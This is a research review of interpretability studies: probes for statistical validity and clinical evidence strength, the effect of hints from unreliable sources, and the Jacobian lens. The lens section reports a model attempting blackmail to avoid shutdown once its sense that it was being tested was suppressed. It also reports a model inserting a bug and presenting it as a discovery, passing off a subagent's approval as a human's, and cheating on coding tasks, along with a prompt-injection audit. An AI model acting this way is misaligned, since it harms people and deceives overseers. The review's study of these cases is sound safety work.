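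When the models saw the analyst's message alone, the validity probes appeared to do much better, with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88. These are not ordinary AUROCs, however. Pradhan and Goley call the measure separability and define it as

$$\max(\text{AUROC},\ 1 - \text{AUROC})$$

An AUROC of 0 means the probe ranks every pair in the wrong order, which counts as perfect separability. The table gives the ordinary AUROCs for the isolated messages.

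| Trained on → tested on | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Venture capital → marketing | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Marketing → venture capital | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Venture capital → public health | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Marketing → public health | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Public health → venture capital | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Public health → marketing | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A probe trained on the disease messages to detect impossible intervals scores every valid interval in venture capital as more impossible than every fabricated one. The probe's direction separates valid from invalid intervals in both domains, but the invalid ones lie at opposite ends, so the direction can't represent "these numbers are invalid". The ordinary AUROCs average 0.40 in Qwen and 0.46 in OLMo, slightly worse than guessing.

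The size of the numbers could explain this pattern. The fabricated messages in venture capital and marketing end with tiny p-values (0.0000001 and 0.00003), while the fabricated disease message ends with a larger correlation than the valid one. A direction that tracked the size of the last number would transfer between the first two domains and invert in the third. Pradhan and Goley instead attribute the inversion to a difference between two kinds of error, excessive precision and an excessive correlation. Either way, the models have no single representation of validity that these probes can find.

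In the full chat, even separability falls to 0.52 and 0.56. Pradhan and Goley describe the signal as suppressed, but their result concerns transfer between domains. Within venture capital, a probe on OLMo's activations still separated valid from impossible statistics in the full chat, with an AUROC of 0.995. This isn't evidence of a judgment of validity either, because in that domain only the impossible version contains a p-value, which the probe could be detecting. The activations still contain information that distinguishes the two messages, but the probes don't find a general signal that something is wrong with the numbers.

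### Tracing the estimate back to the words

To find out where in the network the analyst's wording affects the estimate, Pradhan and Goley used causal tracing, a relative of activation patching. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on the chat, with the answer already started so that the next token is the first digit of the estimate, and record the activations and the average digit that the model predicts.
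2. Run it again with random noise added to the words that describe the analyst's method and statistics, which changes the prediction.
3. Repeat the noisy run, each time restoring the original activations at one layer and one group of positions, and measure how much of the original prediction returns.

In Qwen, restoring the activations at the analyst's words had the most effect in the lower layers. Around layers 46 to 52, the largest effect shifted to the last position of the prompt. The curves for valid and impossible statistics were nearly identical. When most of the other sources agreed with the analyst, restoring the activations at her words had almost no effect. OLMo showed a similar pattern, but the shift came earlier and the effects were smaller.

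A second analysis added up how much each attention head and MLP in Qwen pushed the answer towards the analyst's figure. Their combined effect was towards her figure when her method was plausible and away from it when the method was specious. Replacing valid statistics with impossible ones did not produce a similar shift.

Pradhan and Goley conclude that the models use their representation of methodological style to decide how much weight to give a source, but the tracing supports a weaker claim. The noise removes the analyst's whole description, including the concrete details about her data, so the experiment shows where the words have an effect but doesn't isolate the effect of style. Steering along the style probe's direction would test their conclusion more directly. Similar curves also don't show that the model processes valid and impossible statistics in the same way, because they only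 record where the words matter. The absence of any correction in the second analysis is better evidence for that.

The first digit is also a crude measure of an estimate. In some of the disease chats, the analyst says 10.5% and the others average 2.8%, so an estimate that moves from their average to her figure goes up, but its first digit drops from 2 to 1.

### Telling the model to check

Pradhan and Goley tried three additional instructions in chats where the analyst appeared alone. A general request to evaluate all sources critically changed little. A request to verify that each source's statistics are consistent reduced the influence of impossible statistics in most models, but usually reduced the influence of valid ones too. The third, a checklist, told the models to check whether intervals and p-values fit the sample size, whether correlations exceed known upper limits, and whether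 the method suits the study. The checklist isn't a realistic remedy because it requires knowing the kinds of error in advance.

They conclude that the instructions only produce blanket scepticism, but the results for the checklist look better. The table gives the index with and without the checklist.

| Model | Impossible, without | Impossible, with | Valid, without | Valid, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
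| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

No model meets Pradhan and Goley's standard of trusting impossible statistics less without trusting valid ones any less, though GPT-5.4 comes close. But the checklist widened the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics in all six models, from 0.04 to 0.18 on average. Qwen and OLMo are the clearest failures, since the checklist made them trust the impossible statistics more.

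The models can therefore use some of their ability to find errors in the middle of a disagreement if they are told what to look for. Without that instruction, they mostly don't seem to check. A model that can judge a source doesn't necessarily do so whenever it reads one. If it calls an interval impossible when asked, it may still not have assessed that interval a moment earlier, when it was writing an estimate.

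Training may explain why the models don't check statistics by default. Keeping track of which writers are reliable helps a model predict text, but verifying published statistics helps little because they are almost always internally consistent. Later training didn't fix this in OLMo 3. Pradhan and Goley compared four stages of its post-training and found that the difference in the index between plausible and specious methods grew from 0.44 to 0.61, while the difference between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06.

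### Advice from a source declared worthless

In the chats, a model has to work out that a source is unreliable. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tested what happens when the prompt states it. They gave small reasoning models multiple-choice questions with four options and added a hint about one option, which could be right or wrong. Hints such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by an average of 2.40 in Qwen 3.5 2B and 2.08 in Gemma 4 E2B. A professor's hint raised them more, by 3.86 and 3.42, but the dog's effect was still large.

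A dog's reliability is hard to put into numbers, so Guo and colleagues also attributed the hint to a predictor with a declared accuracy $r$. When it is wrong, it picks one of the three incorrect options at random. If X is the correct answer, the predictor names it with probability $r$. If X is incorrect, the predictor names it with probability $(1-r)/3$. Under Bayes' rule, the log-odds of X should therefore change by

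$$\log \frac{r}{(1-r)/3} = \log \frac{3r}{1-r}$$

At 25% accuracy, which is chance level with four options, the formula gives $\log 1 = 0$, so the hint carries no information. Below 25%, the hint is evidence against X. The table compares this benchmark with the average shifts in the two models.

| Declared accuracy | Benchmark | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | +1.72 | +2.00 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +1.52 | +2.53 |
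| 25% | 0 | +1.59 | +2.70 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +1.68 | +3.30 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +1.91 | +3.99 |

When the predictor's declared accuracy is at chance level, the shift is large enough to raise an answer's probability from 50% to 83% in Gemma and 94% in Qwen. The models move towards the suggested answer even when the predictor is always wrong, which means that answer can't be correct. Raising the declared accuracy from 5% to 95% should add 5.89 to the shift, but it adds only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Qwen's shift at 95% is almost exactly right, probably by coincidence, since it moves too far towards the suggested answer at every lower accuracy in the table.

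Warnings reduced the effect but did not remove it. When the hint came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", both models still shifted towards it by about 0.44. In another test, the hint appeared in an excerpt from a website, and the prompt included an instruction not to rely on it. This reduced the shifts by 1 to 2 units, to between about 1 and 2.

These shifts may have causes other than trust in the source. In some of the reasoning, the models treat the suggestion as a user instruction they have to follow. Mentioning an option may also make a model more likely to choose it, regardless of who is said to favour it. A control prompt that draws attention to an option without saying anyone supports it would help separate these explanations. The models are also small, with about 2 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

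The models can move away from a suggestion, though. When the professor thought the answer was *not* X, the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. If a predictor that is always wrong suggests X, that is even stronger evidence against X, but the model has to infer this itself.

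## The strength of clinical evidence

A medical claim may rest on several large trials or on a single small one. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, looked for this difference in the activations of 22 models. The study concerns how well evidence supports a claim, rather than assessments of a person or an outlet. Linear probes predicted the strength of the evidence better than chance, but the grades the models gave when asked were almost unrelated to the labeled strength.

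That looks like an unspoken assessment, but a classifier given only the words of the claims did better than the probes. About 96% of the labels also come from an automatic score, and the models' prompt doesn't seem to have included an explanation of the score.

### The claims and the two ways of grading them

Tayebi Arasteh collected 45,134 short claims from six public sources. Of these, 20,611 have a grade for the strength of their evidence: high, moderate, low or very low. The graded claims come from four of the sources.

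| Source | Graded claims | Basis of the grade | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trialstreamer, a database of clinical trials | 19,870 | Automatic score for risk of bias | Polished surfaces were insignificantly rougher than glazed ones (very low) |
| Medical reversals | 395 | Standing of a practice before a trial overturned it | Locked boxes for pesticides (high) |
| Community Preventive Services Task Force | 224 | Type and strength of the recommendation | School-based asthma programmes (high) |
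| US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) | 122 | Letter grade | Syphilis screening in pregnancy (high) |

All the models are open-weight and have 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Twelve are general-purpose, six are adapted to medicine and four are reasoning models.

For each claim, Tayebi Arasteh recorded the residual stream at the last token and trained a logistic regression to predict the grade. The probe gives each grade $k$ a probability $p_k$, and a weighted average turns these into a single score:

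$$s(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} r_k\, p_k(h)$$

Here $r_k$ is the rank of the grade, from 1 for very low to 4 for high. If the probe gives a claim a 30% chance of being very low, 50% of being low and 20% of being moderate, the score is 1×0.3 + 2×0.5 + 3×0.2 = 1.9, slightly below "low". The probes were trained on 14,425 claims and tested on another 3,093.

Tayebi Arasteh also asked the models to rate the strength of evidence for each test claim with one of the four grades. One version of the prompt contained no examples, and the other contained eight labelled examples, two for each grade. Without examples, six of the 22 models gave no usable grades because they either nearly always chose the same one or didn't follow the format. Tayebi Arasteh left these out of the comparison.

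### The gap between the probes and the answers

The probes' median AUROC was 71.8 out of 100. This is an average of four AUROCs, each of which measures how well the probes distinguish one grade from the other three. The table compares the probes with the models' stated grades, using medians across models.

| | Probes | Stated, no examples | Stated, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grade | 47.1% | 22.2% | 21.8% |
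| Rank correlation with the labels | 0.34 | −0.03 | 0.08 |

Averaged over the models, the gap in accuracy is 25 percentage points without examples and 27 with them. Tayebi Arasteh takes 25% as chance because there are four grades, so the accuracy of the stated grades is at or slightly below chance.

But the four grades are not equally common. In the test set, 48.5% of claims are labelled "low", so a classifier that always answered "low" would beat the typical probe. Always answering "moderate" would get 24.6%, and always answering "high" would get 2.5%. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on which label a model defaults to. Without examples, the models did better than the probes on claims labelled "moderate" and about 40 points worse on those labelled "low" or "very low", which suggests that they often defaulted to "moderate". The probes could learn from their training data that "low" is the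 most common label. The models' prompts did not include this information, and the eight examples, two per grade, even implied that the grades were equally common.

The rank correlation is a fairer comparison because it depends only on the order of the claims. If a model graded every claim one grade stronger than its label, the correlation would barely change. The near-zero values mean that the order of the claims by stated grade has almost no relation to their order by label.

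The AUROC of 71.8 also makes the signal look stronger than it is for most claims. The average gives the grade "high" a quarter of the weight, although only 77 of the 3,093 test claims have it. Most high-grade claims are medical reversals, which have a median length of 130 words, compared with 22 for claims from Trialstreamer. They should be very easy to tell apart. If the probes did so perfectly, the AUROC for "high" would be 100 and the other three would average

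$$\frac{4 \times 71.8 - 100}{3} \approx 62.4$$

The true figure for "high" may be lower than 100, but this estimate fits another of Tayebi Arasteh's results. The probes' median AUROC was 59.9 when they graded claims from a single source, where differences between sources couldn't help.

### What the words alone reveal

The probes may just have picked up words that are common in well-supported claims. To test this, Tayebi Arasteh trained a classifier that doesn't use a language model. It uses TF-IDF features, which count how often words and short strings of characters occur in a claim and give less weight to those that occur in many claims.

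A word-counting classifier reached an AUROC of 78.9, higher than the probe for any of the 22 models. The probes did beat, by about 11 points, a simpler classifier based on the length of the claim, the frequency of its words and the number of hedging terms. So the cue is in the vocabulary and goes beyond hedging or length. In the study of prompt writers, by contrast, Deas and McKeown's probes did better than a word-counting classifier at most layers.

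The activations could do worse than a word-based classifier and still contain a weak signal about evidence, alongside an imprecise record of the words. Tayebi Arasteh looked for such a signal by adding the word-based score to the activations and training a combined classifier. If the activations contributed something new, the combination should have done better than the words alone, but it did 5.6 points worse on average.

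This result probably reflects the classifier as much as the activations. The combined classifier could have matched the word-based one by giving the activations no weight. Its worse performance is a sign of overfitting, which happens when a classifier with many inputs fits accidents of its training data. Overfitting could hide a small contribution from the activations.

Overfitting may also explain why the signal did not get stronger in larger models. In the Qwen3 family, the AUROC fell from 75.7 in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 70.4 at 14 billion, then rose to 72.5 at 32 billion. Tayebi Arasteh suggests that larger models organise information in ways that are harder for a linear probe to read. But larger models also tend to have longer activations, which give the probe more weights to fit with the same number of claims. The combined classifier's loss also grew, from 2.0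 points in the smallest model to 7.2 at 14 billion parameters, then shrank to 4.7 at 32 billion. Repeating the test with activations compressed to the same length would show whether size itself matters.

The signal was weakest in the four reasoning models, which averaged 2.2 points below the others. Three models that learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 account for this gap, with AUROCs between 69.5 and 69.9. The fourth, HuatuoGPT-o1 8B, scored 71.5, about the same as Llama-3.1 8B. With so few models and such small differences, the result is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

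Tayebi Arasteh also tested whether the probes and the word-based classifier ranked the better-supported claim higher in pairs of claims with different grades. The probes did 8 to 9 points worse than the classifier, whether the paired claims had similar or very different wording. The dataset contains almost no pairs of nearly identical claims with different grades, which would be the most informative because counting words can't separate them.

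Preventive medicine could supply claims that are worded alike but graded differently. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States Preventive Services Task Force* explains that the task force gives screening for colorectal cancer an A for people aged 50 to 75, a B for those aged 45 to 49 and a C for those over 75. A probe that correctly ranked many such claims by grade would have to use something other than general vocabulary, although the model might have memorised the recommendations.

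The probes may detect a small signal beyond the words. After Tayebi Arasteh statistically removed the influence of the word-based score, the probes' scores still had a rank correlation of 0.114 with the labels. Tayebi Arasteh reports this as not significant in any model, which is puzzling, because with 3,093 claims a correlation of that size would normally lie about six standard errors from zero. Even if the remaining signal is real, it may reflect word order and similarities in meaning, which activations capture and a word count misses, rather than a judgment about evidence.

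### Transfer, truth and steering

The probes didn't transfer to other ways of grading evidence. Tayebi Arasteh trained them on two of the three grading systems (those of Trialstreamer and the two task forces) and tested them on the third. The median AUROC was 52.0, no better than with shuffled labels.

The three systems measure different things, so this is not strong evidence against a general sense of evidence quality. According to the USPSTF's *Grade Definitions*, an A requires high certainty of a substantial net benefit, while a B can mean high certainty of a moderate one, so the letter combines the strength of the evidence with the size of the benefit. A D means moderate or high certainty that a service has no net benefit or does more harm than good. Tayebi Arasteh nevertheless maps D to "very low", so a claim about screening for genital herpes, for example, gets the lowest evidence grade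 even though the task force may be quite sure about it. Even a model with an excellent sense of evidence would fail to transfer between such labels. There is also very little training data when Trialstreamer is left out, because the two task forces supply only 346 claims.

Transfer to new medical topics was better on average, with a median AUROC of 58.0, but it ranged from 38.7 for excessive alcohol use to 100 for cardiovascular disease. Tayebi Arasteh attributes the high values to topics where a claim's grade can be inferred from its source.

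Well-supported claims are usually true, so a probe for evidence might instead detect truth. To control for this, Tayebi Arasteh built a separate set in which each evidence grade had equal numbers of true and false claims. On this set, the evidence direction predicted truth about as well as chance (AUROC 50.4) and was at right angles to the truth direction. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models represent evidence and truth separately.

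The set doesn't support this very well. Nearly all its low-grade claims come from Evidence Inference, a collection of trial results in sentences such as "Vitamin A significantly increases serum iron compared with placebo". Tayebi Arasteh made the false claims by reversing the result, here by replacing "increases" with "decreases". The high-grade claims come from other sources with a different style. On this set, the probe for evidence had an AUROC of 99.9, far above its usual 71.8, so it was probably identifying the source. A direction that identifies the source would also fail to predict truth. The signal for truth was also faint, as a probe for truth reached only 58.5 in a test on 34 low-grade claims.

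Tayebi Arasteh also tried steering six of the models by adding the evidence direction at the last token of the claim. This affected the certainty the models expressed no more than adding random directions did. The evidence direction raised certainty more than the random ones in three models but not in the other three. Tayebi Arasteh draws no causal conclusion. The test measured expressed certainty rather than the grade a model gives, so the models could still use the direction, but there is no evidence that they do.

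### Flagging weak claims

Even a signal that comes from vocabulary can be useful. Tayebi Arasteh trained a probe to separate claims graded low or very low from the rest, so that a clinician could check the weakest ones first. Its median AUROC was 69.2.

The probe's accuracy is 70.6%, but 72.9% of the test claims are weak, so flagging every claim as weak would be more accurate. The probe is better suited to ranking claims for review than to deciding which ones are weak. Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges that a word-based classifier performs about as well. Such a classifier also works with models whose activations are private.

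### Labels made from words

The success of the word-based classifier is less surprising because most of the labels depend on the output of another word-based classifier. Trialstreamer supplies 19,870 of the 20,611 graded claims, and their labels depend on a score for risk of bias, which is the chance that flaws in a trial's methods distorted its result. In *Trialstreamer*, Marshall, Nye and colleagues (2020) produce this score with a logistic regression trained on the titles and abstracts of trials that reviewers had assessed by hand. Its only inputs are single words and sequences of two or three words.

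The claim is a snippet from the same trial's abstract that states the main finding. When Tayebi Arasteh's word-based classifier predicts the label from this snippet, it is partly reproducing the output of an earlier word-based classifier from a fraction of the text that classifier used. This gives it an advantage it wouldn't have if experts had graded the claims. This lexical baseline is still a valid test of whether the probes need anything beyond words, and they don't. But it can't show whether the models have a deeper judgment of evidence, because such a judgment would have little chance to show when the labels were made from words.

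The score is also only a rough guide to a trial's quality. In Marshall and colleagues' evaluation, it ranked a trial with a low risk of bias above another trial about 80% of the time. As a yes-or-no classifier, it found 46% of the low-risk trials, and only 44% of the trials it classified as low-risk really were. They intended the score for ordering search results, which depends on ranking rather than classification.

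Tayebi Arasteh graded the trials by how their scores ranked within the dataset. The top quarter got "moderate", the middle half "low" and the bottom quarter "very low", and no trial could get "high". With fixed thresholds, nearly all the trials would have had the same grade. Ranking avoids this, but it makes each grade depend on the other trials in the dataset. Adding thousands of better trials would push some claims from "moderate" to "low", even though their evidence hadn't changed.

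The reversals have a different problem. Tayebi Arasteh labels them "high" because they were once standard practice, and describes each as a statement of the earlier belief. But the example about pesticides also includes the later trial, with the numbers of poisonings and the finding that locked boxes did not reduce them, and ends by calling this a reversal. A model that reads this and sensibly rates the evidence for locked boxes as low is marked wrong.

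### A scale the prompt did not explain

Tayebi Arasteh describes the prompt as an instruction to rate the strength of evidence using four grades, and mentions no explanation of the grades. The same four levels already have an established meaning in medicine. The USPSTF notes that GRADE, an international system, uses them to rate bodies of evidence by specific criteria. A model that has learned GRADE would reasonably try to apply it, but the claim about polished and glazed surfaces gives a single finding and no information on how the trial was run, so no expert could tell from it that the trial belongs in the bottom quarter of about 20,000.

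The eight examples, two findings for each grade, could hardly have shown that the grades are bands of a risk-of-bias score, whereas the probes had thousands of labelled claims to learn the pattern from. Tayebi Arasteh accepts that better prompts or a little fine-tuning might narrow the gap.

The gap is easier to interpret when the scale is clear. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), models compared numbers written in different notations. Probes recovered which number was larger, while the models often answered incorrectly. The meaning of "larger" is clear, so a misunderstood scale can't explain the errors. Tuning the internal representations to encode the comparison better also improved the answers, which links the representations to the answers in a way the clinical study does not.

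The statement that the models "do not express" the strength of evidence is therefore too strong if it means that they judged a claim weak and left this out. An answer can disagree with the labels because the model has no judgment, because it applies GRADE, or because the label is poor. Comparing the models with clinicians who grade the same sentences would help separate these cases. Asking the models which of two claims has better support would also help, since the answer would not depend on where one grade ends and the next begins.

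The practical warning is better supported. The wording of a clinical claim contains a usable cue to its estimated risk of bias, but the grades these models give do not reflect that cue. A reader who used those grades to judge the quality of the trials would be misled, whether or not the models contain any assessment of the evidence beyond its wording.

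## Reading words off the activations with the Jacobian lens

A probe detects only the judgment that researchers trained it to detect. A probe for the strength of clinical evidence will score even a text that the model has taken for a hoax, and the score won't show that the model took it for one. The Jacobian lens needs no labels. It turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the model is, on average, disposed to say, so it can reveal a judgment that nobody thought to look for. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In one of their cases, "fake" was among the top words while a Claude model was processing fabricated search results, which it then ignored in its reply.

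### From a small change to a list of words

The model scores every token in its vocabulary by multiplying the last layer's residual stream by a fixed matrix of weights, the unembedding matrix $W_U$. An activation from a middle layer has to pass through the remaining layers before this step, and the Jacobian lens replaces those layers with an estimate of their average effect.

To get this estimate, imagine adding a tiny amount to one number in the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes through the later layers and shifts the numbers in the last layer, both at the same position and, through attention, at later ones. Dividing each shift by the size of the original change gives a rate, and the table of all these rates is the Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text that resembles training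 data:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ t' \ge t,\ \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average, and $t'$ runs over position $t$ and all later positions. The result is one square matrix per layer. The readout for an activation is then

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

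In a simplified example, activations have two numbers and the vocabulary has two words. The score for "fake" is the first number in the last layer, and the score for "true" is the second. Suppose that adding 0.1 to the first number in a middle layer raises the last layer's second number by 0.1 on average, and adding 0.1 to the second raises the last layer's first number by 0.2. Leaving out the rescaling, a middle-layer activation of (1, 3) gives

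$$J h = \begin{pmatrix}0&2\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}6\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

so "fake" scores 6 and "true" scores 1.

An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix directly to the middle-layer activation, as if the later layers changed nothing. In the example, it would give "true" 3 and "fake" 1, which is the wrong order. In real models the two lenses agree in the last few layers but differ earlier. Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100 by depth, so layer 58 is 58% of the way through the model. On one question with the answer "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but before layer 58 it produced only fragments such as "vah".

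The averaging matters because an activation's effect on a single prompt depends on that prompt's instructions. If a prompt tells the model to answer "true" whenever a document is a forgery, activity that represents forgery will make "true" more likely. In most other texts, the same activity would make words such as "fake" more likely. Averaging over many prompts keeps the usual link to words such as "fake" and dilutes the unusual link to "true". Because the average also covers later positions, a high rank means that the model could readily say the word at some point, not necessarily next.

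Each word therefore has its own direction at each layer. Apart from the rescaling, a word's score is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, as with a linear probe, but the weights come from the model's own computation instead of labels. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be built by adding up a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The part of the model's activations that lies in the J-space accounts for at most 10% of their variation. They compare the J-space to the global workspace proposed in neuroscience. In that theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models experience anything.

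### Search results that the model ignored

The fabricated search results come from a safety audit. An auditing agent told Claude Opus 4.5 to search for whatever it was curious about, and the model looked up recent interpretability research. The auditor returned invented results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. At one position in these results, the lens's top words included "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison". A prompt injection is an attack that plants instructions or false information in material a model retrieves.

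The model's reply ignored the results and described made-up progress in interpretability. When the user asked whether it had seen the results, the words the lens read from the middle layers at the question mark included "transparency", "honest", "truth" and "disclosure".

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model recognised the results as an attack and left them out for that reason. The first claim is plausible, because "injection" fits this situation and few others. They infer the second from the order of events. They report no test in which they removed these words from the activations and had the model reply again.

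Gurnee and colleagues did remove similar words in another scenario, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email. The model has an opportunity for blackmail because it learns that an executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. They removed the directions for 28 such words, including "scenario" and "simulation", throughout the middle layers. The share of responses in which the model called the situation a test in its reasoning fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

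The directions therefore seem to affect both what the model writes and what it does, although removing the directions for 28 unrelated words would help check whether the damage is more general. But the model usually wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested, so this judgment was mostly explicit.

The lens can also help interpret a feature from a sparse autoencoder. For one feature, the top words in the lens were "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The feature was active on passages about neutron capture, a conference in Tallinn and the Hubble constant, which might look like ordinary technical writing but came from hoax and April Fools' papers. It was also active on the blackmail prompt. When it was suppressed there, the number of responses calling the scenario a test fell from 28 to 10 out of 50. The model seems to use one signal for both spoof papers and staged situations, so a reading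 of "fake" may not reflect distrust of a particular source.

### Reactions to a message the model is still reading

Training a model as an assistant changes which words appear in the Jacobian lens's output while the model processes a user's message. Gurnee and colleagues compared a model before and after this training on a message from someone who has taken Tylenol, either a standard dose of 1,000 mg or a dangerous overdose of 8,000 mg. The table shows the top words at layer 58 for the word "is" in "all my pain is gone", before the user has asked for anything.

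| | 1,000 mg | 8,000 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Before assistant training | pain, now, feels | pain, now, feels |
| After assistant training | safely, safe, maximum | unsafe, dangerous, WARNING |

The two messages differ only in the dose, so the dose must account for the change from "safe" to "unsafe".

Two small sets of prompts gave similar results. In nine prompts, the user mentions a death in passing while asking for practical help, such as how to preserve a late relative's letters. In ten others, the user describes a hazard without noticing it, such as sanding old paint without a respirator. Gurnee and colleagues chose words for each set, including "sorry" and "grief" for the first and "danger" and "toxic" for the second. After assistant training, these words tended to rank at or near the top while the model was still processing the user's message, whereas before training they usually ranked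 that high only once the reply had begun. This is likely because an assistant no longer has to predict the user's next word, so it can use the positions in the user's message to prepare its response.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the lens as a way to see "what Claude is thinking but not saying". That description fits the search results better than these reactions. The models wrote similar replies before and after assistant training, and in the bereavement example both versions wrote "I'm sorry for your loss", so the reaction appeared early but did not stay unspoken. The lens picks out words that a model is disposed to say, so "sorry" may just be part of the upcoming reply.

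The same reaction could go unspoken if the user wanted something else. Later text can't affect the activation at "is", so that activation would be the same if the user went on to ask for a French translation of the message. If the model then translated the message without comment, "dangerous" would have appeared in the lens but not in the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues also found a reaction that did stay unspoken, although it was to the model's own words and not to a person or source. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap, then began its answer for it with the option it had rejected. Immediately afterwards, "BUT" ranked high in the lens, much higher than when they began the answer with the option it preferred. Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the rejected option.

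### Swapping one word for another

To test whether later layers use a word in the lens, Gurnee and colleagues exchange it for another in the activation:

$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

The two columns of $V$ are the directions of the two words, $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and $c$ holds the amount of each direction in the activation $h$. The function $\sigma$ swaps these two amounts, and the rest of the activation stays the same. For example, if the directions are the first two coordinate axes, the activation (5, 1, 7) becomes (1, 5, 7).

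One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appears in the lens but not in the prompt or the answer. Swapping it for "ant" in the activations changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swapping the unspoken step produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swaps of the unspoken step ("spider") take effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer ("8"), so the model does seem to use the unspoken step to work out the answer. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8", so that swapping it changes the answer directly.

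The swaps work better for some concepts than others. Exchanging one country for another redirected answers about the country's capital, language and so on in 42 of 48 trials, but exchanging number words never worked at normal strength. Gurnee and colleagues suggest the model either handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them along directions the lens misses.

An experiment with Spanish passages is more relevant to unspoken assessments, because the same word mattered for some tasks and not for others. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks. Swapping it for "French" changed the language the model named, and changed its example of a famous author in that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But after the swap, the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence.

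A word's appearance in the lens therefore does not show that the model uses it for the task at hand. "Fake" might determine how the model answers a question about a source's honesty but have no effect on how it summarises that source. None of the swaps tested whether replacing one judgment of a source with another, such as "fake" with "genuine", changes what the model writes about that source.

Conversely, a model can use a property whose name never reaches the top of the lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model passages with a distinctive dialect, register or tone. When the model had to predict the next word, its prediction fit the property, for example by continuing a British passage with "colour", but the property's name appeared at few or no positions in the passage. The name appeared at several positions in the same passage when the model had to name the property. Likewise, asking a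 model whether a source is reliable could make a word appear in the lens that wouldn't appear if the model were only summarizing the source.

The lens is best suited to finding unspoken judgments that the model could state if asked. In the hiring experiments, race and gender affected decisions without appearing in the models' reasoning. If that influence doesn't activate the words for race or gender, the lens would miss it.

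### What is fake, and who thinks so?

The word "fake" appeared in several of Gurnee and colleagues' cases, apparently with a different meaning each time. It seemed to refer to the search results in one case and to the whole situation in the blackmail scenario. It also appeared when Opus 4.6 had failed to find a bug in some code and was about to insert one and present it as a discovery, and when the model was passing off its own subagent's approval as a human's. It appeared again when a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks received an ordinary request to write a credit-card validator.

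The researchers inferred these meanings from context, because the lens gives only a list of words. They acknowledge that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are connected. Even in the search case, "fake" could partly reflect what the model was about to write, because its own reply was also invented.

A high-ranking word may not be a judgment. When Gurnee and colleagues told a model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, "python" rose sharply in the lens. The output of a separate probe for the actual programming language, built to exclude the J-space, hardly changed. In other tests, mentioning a concept in the prompt was often enough to make it appear in the lens. If the blogger's report on the warehouse fire calls the official account a hoax, finding "hoax" in the lens would be weak evidence of which report the model trusts. The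 word could reflect the blogger's opinion rather than the model's, and the lens can't show whose judgment an activation represents.

The lens is also limited by the vocabulary, because each direction belongs to a single token. "Blackmail" shows up only as "black", and "prompt injection" as two separate words. A criticism such as "this interval is too narrow for the sample" has no token of its own. Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions for longer words and phrases. One of them reads "blackmail" directly, but it sometimes shows the model's final answer and misses the steps before it.

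In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise, and it is unclear whether those layers lack content that words could express or the lens fails to detect it. In the last few layers, the lists mainly predict the next token. Even in the layers between, some lists make no sense.

The lens may also miss an impression of a person. In one transcript, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka alone at 3 a.m., and Opus 4.6 answered in Russian. A tool that translates activations into sentences indicated that the model already took the user to be Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The lens, checked at a single layer, showed no words specific to Russian at that point. Either the lens missed this impression or the other tool's output was wrong.

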